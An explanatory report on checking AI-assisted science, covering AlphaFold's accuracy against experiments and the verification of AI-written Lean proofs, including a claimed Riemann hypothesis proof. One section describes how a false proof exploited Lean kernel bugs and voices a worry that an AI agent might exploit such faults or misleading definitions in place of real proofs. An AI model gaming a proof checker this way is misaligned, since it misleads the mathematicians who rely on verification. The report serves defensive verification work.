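This comparison favored the published models because scientists had fitted them to the same X-ray data. A fairer standard is how much two measurements of the same protein differ, so Terwilliger and colleagues compared 926 pairs of high-quality structures, each pair showing the same protein in two different kinds of crystal. The table shows how far residues were from their positions in the published model or, in the last row, in the other crystal. Kovalevskiy and colleagues give the median for the lowest band.

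| Residues compared | Median difference | More than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two kinds of crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even where AlphaFold's confidence scores were highest, its errors were about twice as large as the differences between two experimental structures of the same protein. Proteins flex, and crystals press on them in different ways, but these effects explain only about half of the disagreement between prediction and experiment.

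Side chains matter because they often do the protein's chemical work. Among residues that scored above 70, 20% of the predicted side chains differed clearly from the published model, and at least 7% were incompatible with the X-ray data. For the pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on the residues that matter most, though it might have been expected to because evolution tends to preserve them. Of the 733 residues named in the scientific papers about these proteins, AlphaFold got the side chains of 53 clearly wrong, which is also 7%.

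Whether such errors matter depends on what the prediction is used for. Paul Adams, one of the researchers, says in Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?* that the predictions are very useful for comparing the overall shapes of proteins to study their evolution. But he thinks nothing replaces experimental data for working out how a drug fits into a protein.

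An experimental structure can also be less accurate than a predicted one. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures proteins in solution, without a crystal. Kovalevskiy and colleagues cite a study of 904 human proteins in which AlphaFold's prediction fitted the NMR data significantly better than the published structure in 30% of cases, and significantly worse in only 2%. Agreement with a measurement is also only reliable if the data are interpreted correctly. In materials science, automated analysis misinterpreted measurements of supposedly new materials.

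### Using a prediction to solve an experiment

A crystallographer can have excellent X-ray data and still be unable to work out a protein's structure. Calculating a map of the protein's electron density requires both the strength of each scattered X-ray wave and its phase, the point in its cycle at which it arrives, but the detector records only the strength.

*Molecular replacement* gets around this by borrowing phases from a similar structure:

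1. A computer turns and shifts the similar structure inside a model of the crystal until the scattering it would produce resembles the measured scattering.
2. It calculates phases from the structure in that position and combines them with the measured strengths to make a first map.
3. The scientist, or a program, corrects the structure to fit the map, calculates better phases and repeats the process.

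The method usually needs a starting structure within about 1.5 Å of the true one. Before AlphaFold, researchers normally had to find a measured structure of a related protein. If there wasn't one, the work could stall until someone did further experiments to find the phases.

Biologists can now use a prediction as the starting structure for molecular replacement, which also tests it against the X-ray data. If the prediction is badly wrong, it will not match the data well in any position in the crystal. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes software that automates the work, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues summarise its results. Terwilliger's team took 215 recent structures that had originally needed extra experiments to find the phases, which suggests that ordinary molecular replacement had failed. Molecular replacement with AlphaFold predictions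 worked for 208 of them. For 87% of the 215, the software went on to place at least half of the residues within 2 Å of the published structure.

Phases borrowed from a wrong prediction can make its mistakes appear in the map, so checking the prediction against that map can be circular. To guard against this, crystallographers set aside a small share of the X-ray measurements, often about 5%, and never use them to adjust the structure. They then check how well the finished structure predicts those measurements. The error is called the free R value, and lower is better. The comparison with X-ray maps used the 102 structures from this set of 215 that had a free R value of 0.30 or less.

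Some predictions are easier to test by changing the protein than by measuring its shape. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe work on midnolin, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. AlphaFold predicted that midnolin binds to a particular strand in its target proteins. When researchers altered or removed that strand in several targets, midnolin no longer bound to them. This result supports the predicted point of contact, but it doesn't confirm the position of every atom.

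### From a few hundred tests to millions of predictions

Nobody will measure all 214 million proteins in the database, so trust in most predictions has to rest on a sample. In the main phase of CASP's 2024 round, Yuan and colleagues scored 74 proteins or parts of proteins, and at least one group got the overall fold right for every one. Even if a single program had done this on a random sample, it could still have a failure rate of 4%, because a program that fails that often would have about a 5% chance of getting all 74 right. Across the whole database, that rate would mean more than 8 million wrong folds.

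The sample is also biased, because it contains only proteins that somebody managed to measure, and these tend to be stable and easy to work with. According to *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025), AlphaFold also tends to predict these proteins with high confidence. In the study by Terwilliger and colleagues, 86% of residues had confidence scores above 90 and only 2% had scores below 70. Across all human proteins, the figures are 36% and 42%.

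The confidence scores help to correct for this. The error rates in the table imply that about 13% of the residues in that study were more than 2 Å out of place. If the error rate for each score were the same across all human proteins, the figure would be a little over 40%. This is a rough estimate, since the rate for low scores comes from very few residues, and many low-scoring residues have no fixed position to predict. But it shows why a success rate from one set of proteins can't simply be applied to another. The experiments support trusting predictions with a given score, provided that predictions with that score are equally accurate for proteins that nobody has measured.

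Some direct evidence that AlphaFold's confident predictions are right comes from treating cells with a chemical that links residues close to each other, then identifying the linked pairs. In a correct structure, the residues in each pair should be near enough for the link to reach. Kovalevskiy and colleagues cite a study that used this method in human cells on proteins with no measured structure. AlphaFold's confident predictions were consistent with 92% of the links, compared with 89–99% for measured structures of other proteins. Because the links are long, the method tests the overall shape and can't detect small errors.

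Low-scoring regions are much harder to check. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* identifies 551 predictions of human proteins with a long stretch that scored below 70 but still looked like properly folded protein. Only 129 of these proteins had any structure in the Protein Data Bank, and only 35 had one that covered enough of the low-scoring stretch for comparison. A few predictions matched the known structures very well, including parts of a large complex that helps cells start making proteins, so a low score doesn't always mean the predicted structure is wrong.

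The number of predicted structures that no one has measured is still growing. In May 2026, Callaway and Naddaf reported on a new open atlas of structures predicted by another program, ESMFold2 (*New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

### Do the programs predict or remember?

A blind test prevents a program from looking up the answer, but the program's training data may include a very similar protein. If the program is mostly reproducing structures from that data, good results on familiar proteins are weak evidence of how well it predicts unfamiliar ones.

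For single proteins, most of the evidence suggests that predictions are not simply recalled from known structures. Yuan and colleagues found no significant link between a prediction's accuracy and whether the Protein Data Bank already held a similar structure. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a test in which researchers withheld the evolutionary information and gave AlphaFold decoy structures of widely varying accuracy. Ranking the decoys by AlphaFold's confidence put them almost in order of accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.925. AlphaFold had apparently learned something general about which shapes suit which sequences.

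AlphaFold can miss the effects of an unnatural change. One target in the 2024 round was a fragment of a protein from a bird virus, cut off partway through a region that normally forms a helix. In the experiment, the cut end folded back and joined a flat sheet of strands, but most groups predicted an extended helix. Yuan and colleagues suspect that cutting the protein changed its shape and that the programs did not respond to the cut.

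Recall is a bigger worry for drugs and other small molecules that attach to proteins. AlphaFold 2 leaves them out. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include them, and it did better than every competing group when CASP's organisers ran it on sets of drug-like molecules from two pharmaceutical companies. Its median error was just over 1 Å. Researchers usually count anything under 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that a chemist choosing which compound to make next would want about 1 Å. Roughly half of the predictions met that standard.

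These were fairly easy cases, because the Protein Data Bank already held structures of the same proteins with related molecules attached. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a recent benchmark in which such programs were much less accurate for new kinds of pairing.

Newer systems may be better at this. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a benchmark designed to test unfamiliar pairings. In August the OpenBind project released a prediction program and 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached (Colbert 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). Such structures are a fair test only for programs that haven't trained on them. OpenBind hopes to produce 500,000 structures within five years, largely to train future programs.

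A correct position doesn't show how strongly a drug binds, which often matters more. In the 2024 round, groups also had to rank molecules by binding strength. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.42 (Kendall's τ), so about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers supplied the measured structures.

### Proteins with several shapes, or none

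Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, but AlphaFold normally predicts only one. CASP's 2024 round included ten targets with several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and entrants accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one. For all five, the Protein Data Bank already held partly similar structures.

Predictions for flexible proteins are also hard to check. In a protein from a turkey virus, groups often predicted a helix where NMR had shown a flexible loop. Yuan and colleagues think the helix may be a real shape that the protein sometimes takes, rather than an error. If so, only an experiment that observes the protein in that shape could confirm the prediction.

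Some protein regions, like the start of p53, have no stable shape. When AlphaFold has no useful prediction for a region, it often outputs wide loops that touch nothing and have badly distorted bonds. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* calls this pattern "barbed wire". In this case, an expert can see at a glance that the coordinates are meaningless.

A high confidence score in a disordered region is more misleading than a low one. Some disordered regions fold only when they bind to another molecule, and AlphaFold may confidently predict the folded form even when that molecule isn't included in the prediction. For example, part of the start of the protein p53 forms a short helix when it binds to the protein MDM2. Researchers would see the helix if they studied the bound form, but would find a loose strand if they studied p53 alone.

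## How was a proof that nobody had read accepted within days?

No measurement can show that a mathematical proof is right, so mathematicians usually check proofs by reading them, which becomes slower and less reliable as proofs get longer. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it contained an error, which he repaired with a former student, Richard Taylor. The final version appeared in 1995. It is 129 pages long and took months of painstaking work to check, according to Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*.

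Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture was even harder to check. The conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The proof combined a long text with large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and ended up 99% certain that it was right, but they could not certify all of the calculations.

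Hales and his collaborators then wrote a formal proof, in which a computer could check every step. They finished it in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

### What Lean checks

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing formal proofs and checking them. Hales's team used older ones, but Lean is now the most popular among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

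Every theorem in Lean has a *statement*, which is the exact claim, and a *proof*. Suppose the statement is that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of the theorem is a recipe that takes any such pair and reverses its order. To check the recipe, Lean confirms that the new pair starts with a proof of B and ends with a proof of A. Lean would reject a recipe that left the pair in its original order, because a proof of A would be where a proof of B belongs.

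The *kernel* is the small part of Lean that makes these comparisons. A longer proof needs more of them, but each one is just as simple, so the kernel can check an argument that no person understands. People usually write short instructions, which other parts of Lean expand into a complete proof. Mistakes in those parts should do no harm, because the kernel checks the finished proof.

Every proof has to start from something. Lean has three standard *axioms*, or starting assumptions:

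- the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use routinely;
- a rule that two statements count as equal if each implies the other;
- a rule for treating related objects as the same, as a clock face does with 9:00 and 21:00.

Authors can add their own axioms, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for a missing proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem relies on, and a "sorry" shows up in that list too.

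Most new proofs also build on Mathlib, the community's shared library. Hales puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines by over 700 contributors. Authors can cite these theorems instead of proving them again. Human experts review additions to the library. Their review matters most for definitions, because the kernel cannot detect a definition that makes sense but describes the wrong thing.

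### From 20 work-years to 11 days

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into formal language by hand. Hales writes that *autoformalisation*, in which an AI system does the translating, became practical in 2026. In March the company Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the best way to pack balls in 24 dimensions. It had about 500,000 lines, as many as the Kepler proof, and pruning later cut it to about 200,000.

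On September 4, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, more than 13.4 million lines long, which its AI had written in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard had a £1 million grant to spend five years formalising part of a more modern proof of the same theorem. He checked the code himself and congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

The code covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but earlier proofs cover the remaining cases. Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. Since a²¹ = (a³)⁷, for example, a solution with exponent 21 would also give a solution with exponent 7, so it is enough to rule out 4 and the odd primes. Fermat ruled out 4, and another team had already written a Lean proof for the "regular" odd primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

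Buzzard thought mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from this formal proof. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was right, and most number theorists were completely sure, because experts had spent three decades reading and using Wiles's argument. When a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared eleven weeks later, there was no earlier proof that experts had read and used.

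### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every complex number except 1. The points where it equals 0, called its zeros, control how the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others have real part ½, which puts them on a single vertical line.

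If so, the number of primes stays as close as possible to the standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis guarantees an error of less than 550 there.

Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, found his proof with Claude. On November 20 he released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive, which contained no comments.

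Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are distributed in evenly spaced sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on. Mathematicians often call this statement the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but Maier points out that many also use the name for a claim about much broader families of functions. The code does not cover that broader claim.

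The work took about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. According to Maier, the argument derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to that. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating these repeated zeros with a very long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

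Readers have since worked out the proof's outline, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides into three steps. The first and hardest gives an upper limit for certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would make those sums exceed the limit, so no zeros lie there. The third uses a known symmetry. Apart from the easy ones, zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none on the left either.

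Alpöge's note gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages. A few days later he said on X that this had been a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that he apologised but said he had not made the number up. Both accounts could be true if the longer version was padded on purpose, and Landymore quotes him as saying he had set out "to lengthmaxx", slang for making something as long as possible. He did not withdraw the proof, and the checks used only the code.

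Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. People used them to check this one.

### Is the statement right?

Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem lets a, b and c be zero. Requiring only a to be positive doesn't fix it, because 5³ + 0³ = 5³. The statement has to require that both a and b are positive, which forces c to be positive too.

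The author can also go wrong in the other direction. If the author adds the condition that a is larger than c, then aⁿ is larger than cⁿ, and aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ. The kernel would accept a short, valid proof of this, but the proof would have nothing to do with Fermat's problem. A person therefore has to read the statement and confirm that it means what it should.

People needed to read very little of the Riemann proof. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two short files contain everything the archive claims to prove, and the other 175,185 files only support them.

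Alpöge did not write the central statement either, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. In ordinary language, the definition is that every complex number s where the zeta function is 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or has the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n.

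Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the "+ 1" is needed to make the list of exceptions start at −2. The number 1 is also an exception because Mathlib has to assign the zeta function a value there. The function has no value at that point, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

A theorem that Guy Robin proved in 1984 also provides an indirect check on the definition. It says that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). At 5,040, the divisors add up to 19,344, just over the limit of about 19,237. At 10,080, they add up to 39,312, below the limit of about 39,878.

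Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality. This is reassuring because someone who doesn't trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can judge the inequality without it. If the definition had been too weak, they probably couldn't have derived the inequality from the proof.

### Does the code compile?

Lean compiles a proof by working through all the files in order, expanding the author's instructions into complete proofs and passing each one to the kernel. If a step fails, Lean reports an error.

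Compiling a very long proof takes a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, he put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory. As he recounts in Xena, he told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even on that machine, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

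The Riemann proof is longer still, but Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all of it on the day of the announcement. The last of the 175,187 files finished compiling at 16:43 UTC, with no errors, according to Sutherland's public log. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that dozens of other people had compiled it too by the next day.

Compiling the code produces a complete record of the proof, which Lean can export as a single file, in this case about 62 gigabytes. Everyone who compiled the code got the same export, including a group that used a sandbox without internet access. This matters because Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a dishonest author could use one to interfere with the checking. The exported file contains only data, so it can't run anything. People could copy it to another computer and check it with a different program.

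### Does the code prove that statement?

A Lean file can compile without errors and still prove something other than what it appears to prove. Lean lets authors change the notation, so the words "Riemann hypothesis" could stand for a much easier statement. An author could also supply a copy of Mathlib with a changed definition.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with the malicious ones and recommends a program called Comparator for checking them.

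Comparator needs a separate file, the *challenge*, that contains the statement but no proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote one that relies only on Mathlib. The program then checks that the statement and every definition behind it match those in the author's code, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

By the evening of November 20, both Comparator and a second, independently written tool had found that the statements matched. Sutherland's log covers five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the version for Dirichlet L-functions. All five use only Lean's three standard axioms. The 8,322 Mathlib files that the proof relied on were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

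The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis. The Dirichlet version passed the same checks, but the evidence for it is slightly weaker because Mathlib had no ready-made definition of it for experts to examine in advance, so people had to read the one in Alpöge's code.

### Could the proof exploit a fault in the kernel?

All of this relies on the kernel being right, and in the summer of 2026 it had an error. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from AI. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's code appeared to show that some starting number never reaches 1.

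Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan found that the code exploited a mistake in the kernel, then reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction. Someone who can prove a contradiction can prove anything, so with this bug a person could have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. To see why, suppose A is both true and false. Because A is true, "A or B" is true for any B, and because A is false, B must be true.

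De Moura (2026) explains the mistake in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define new kinds of objects, and one such definition can contain another. When it does, the kernel builds a simplified copy of the inner definition. The copy left out any information that did not appear in any of the object's components, so the kernel never checked that information. The false proof had a badly formed expression in the omitted information. Another part of Lean would normally have caught the expression first, but a program can bypass that part by sending definitions directly to the kernel.

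Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. More worryingly, the false proof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug. That bug had been public for about a week and was gone from the current version, but Kumar's code had passed an older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

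Checking with a second kernel still made the false proof much harder to write, because it had to exploit two different bugs that worked together. But adding kernels helps only if they don't share bugs. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's own because its author had copied that part of the design.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system that specialises in computer security and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda would have caught. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more faults, also found with AI, that could have let false proofs through.

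This raised an obvious worry about long proofs by AI. If an AI agent can find faults in the kernel, it might use one instead of doing the much harder work of proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, considers the worry theoretical so far. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Nobody could check 17 million lines for such a trick by reading them, though, so people ran the Riemann proof through several kernels. These were the results in Sutherland's log at 22:05 UTC on November 20:

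| Kernel | Written in | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | C++ | Each compiled file | Accepted at about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Rust | The full export | Accepted at 19:05 |
| con-leche | Lean | The full export | Accepted at 21:19 |
| lean4lean | Lean | Each compiled file | Accepted at about 21:55 |
| Lean's own | C++ | The full export | Still running |

Lean4lean stopped before it finished checking five files because they needed more steps than it allows by default. It accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The version of con-leche that came with Lean also gave no result, because it could not handle one of the proof's definitions, so Sutherland used a newer version.

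Alpöge's code uses Lean 4.33.1, which is older than the September release. Even if that version still had one of the faults, a false proof would also have had to pass nanoda and con-leche.

### A kernel that comes with a proof

Unlike the other kernels in the table, con-leche has a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Breitner started working towards this proof in July, during a planned break before the birth of his first child. He asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This would have produced a separate guarantee for each proof it checked. After a few weeks, the modified nanoda could handle a good part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be useful.

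The alternative was to prove once that the kernel is sound, so that it doesn't need to justify each step as it runs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof translates Lean into set theory. Each statement becomes a set, and a proof of the statement becomes a member of that set. A contradiction becomes the empty set. Claude proved that whenever con-leche accepts something as a proof of a statement, the translation of that proof is a member of the corresponding set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a contradiction, the empty set would therefore have a member, which is impossible. The argument covers everything con-leche could accept, so it also covers tricks nobody has thought of yet.

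This depends on some assumptions. One is that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians assume anyway. Another is that the computer runs con-leche as written, since a bug in the software that turns Lean code into a working program could still cause a wrong answer. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Lean's software and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug.

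The checking is also partly circular, because Lean's official kernel, which turned out to have bugs, checked the proof that con-leche is sound. This would matter only if the soundness proof depended on such a bug without anyone noticing, con-leche contained a real mistake, and the Riemann proof relied on that mistake.

Claude was also involved in nearly every stage. It wrote most of the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-leche's own proof, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A sceptic could reasonably ask for checks by programs that Claude did not write. Chris Bailey and Mario Carneiro wrote two such programs, nanoda and lean4lean, and anyone can repeat the checks without Claude. The export is free to download, and con-leche can check it in under four minutes on a large computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

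The Lean and Mathlib communities announced on November 21 that they had "full confidence" in the proof, about 21 hours after Sutherland's computer had finished compiling it. Their statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier, however, writes that this check was still running on the morning of November 22, as were the last stages of the Comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for. The kernel had already accepted every file separately, and no program had rejected any part of the proof.

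The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require the solution to have been in print for at least two years in a suitable publication and to have won general acceptance among mathematicians, 自由時報 reports. Alpöge still has to write the paper, and he expects the argument to become much shorter when he does.

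## What does a machine-checked proof leave unchecked?

The checks on Alpöge's proof established that a statement in Lean follows from Lean's axioms. A person still had to confirm that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. The checks also don't certify any paper that explains the proof in ordinary language, and they don't show why the theorem is true.

### When the statement is hard to read

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* reports that, for the Riemann proof, a person has to read 19 lines of Lean, which cover all five theorems. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make two of the statements about Dirichlet L-functions false, because some of these functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

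Experts can also miss details in a formal statement. When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, it lacked the condition that s is not 1, as Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out. The statement would have been false if Mathlib had assigned the zeta function the value 0 at 1. Because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, the assigned value happens to be about −0.977, so the omission did no harm.

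The statement is short only because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. When the library lacks the necessary definitions, someone has to write them first. The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, relates the overall shape of certain geometric spaces to the polynomial equations that describe shapes inside them. According to Xena, a November 2026 proposal needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib to state the conjecture in Lean, without proving it.

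In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the definitions it relies on may not have been checked carefully. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. According to the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The file stating the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library called Tau Ceti, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's versions carefully.

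Buzzard thinks the best evidence for these definitions is that Lean accepted the proof. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Lean should reject any proof of it. But this check would miss a definition that is too broad. If one of the infinite families accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless. Someone who knows group theory therefore still has to read the 5,600 lines, which is manageable, but nobody seems to have done it yet.

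### Proofs of an easier problem

A public website collects the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a library with Lean statements of many of them. On November 30, 2025, news spread that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had solved problem 124 on its own. Nguyễn (2025) started a forum discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and Buzzard replied within an hour that somebody first needed to confirm that the problem was stated correctly, because something seemed to be wrong with DeepMind's version.

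Aristotle had solved an easier problem than the one people cared about. For certain lists of numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, the problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of them. Erdős stated it in three papers but left out a key condition in two. In the version that Aristotle solved, 1 counts as a power of each number (3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰), so the available powers are

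1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, …

No number in this list is more than 1 larger than the sum of all the numbers before it. The numbers before 9, for example, add up to 17. If sums of those numbers cover every total up to 17, then adding 9 to those totals covers every total up to 26, and the next number extends the range without leaving a gap. Mathematicians already knew this argument as Brown's criterion. Without the three 1s, the list starts at 3 and the argument fails at the first number.

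The Lean proof was correct, but it left the harder problem unsolved. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the library, sorts wrong statements by the source of the mistake. Sometimes the original is clear but the person or AI system translating it gets it wrong, as in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zeros. Sometimes the original leaves out details. Sometimes the original itself is not what its author meant, as happened with problem 124.

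The website's wording of Erdős Problem 728 left out details, so the proof by Aristotle that Kevin Barreto announced on January 4, 2026, settled only one reading of it. Participants in the site's forum then worked out which version Erdős had probably intended. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, to adapt the argument, and the adapted proof settled that version too, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

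AI systems now regularly attempt the problems in DeepMind's library to look for such mistakes, and people revise a statement when a result looks suspicious. This should work best for mistakes that make a problem too easy. A wrong statement that is as hard as the right one could go unnoticed for years, so expert review still matters. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 unsolved conjectures for testing AI systems, took 50 of its statements from the library. An automated pipeline wrote the other 18, and one of the paper's authors reviewed each against the original problem.

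Experts can agree on a Lean statement of a famous conjecture before anyone has a proof, which makes it easy to check that a later proof is of the right theorem. Timothy Chow makes this point in a discussion started by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. When a new paper comes with its own Lean code, an ordinary referee would find it very hard to tell whether the code and the paper state the same theorem.

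### A wrong argument can lead to a correct formal proof

Even when a written theorem matches its machine-checked version, the proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. Their wrong proof of this factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and that product equals −1.

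They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)² and (x + 1), neither of which can be negative in this range, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the argument the user submitted is still wrong.

An AI system usually formalises a proof by revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. Nothing in that process compares the code with the original argument, so Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the original argument is correct. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

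For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle formalised it in Lean. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the draft relied on a rule that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs but didn't always do so. This gap puzzled them because they already had a complete formal proof. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked. The published paper uses Aristotle's rule.

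Formalisation can also reveal mistakes. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) had gaps in its argument that several AI systems missed when its author asked them to review it. GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, found the gaps on the second day of an eight-day formalisation and repaired both the paper and the code. A formal proof can therefore be very useful for correcting a paper, provided somebody finds out what the AI system had to change.

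### Four derivatives or five?

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for a fluid with friction can break down after a finite time. It published a written proof and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the proofs differ.

One unchecked statement is Lemma 8.6 in the written paper, which limits the size of a function calculated from another function, F, by a process that resembles integration. Limiting the calculated function and its first m derivatives requires limits on the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it requires limits on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

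The paper's reason for using four extra derivatives is short enough to follow. Think of F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency of size k:

1. The calculation can make a wave larger by a factor of about k.
2. Taking m derivatives can make it larger again, by a factor of about kᵐ.
3. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are limited, each wave in F is at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴ in size.
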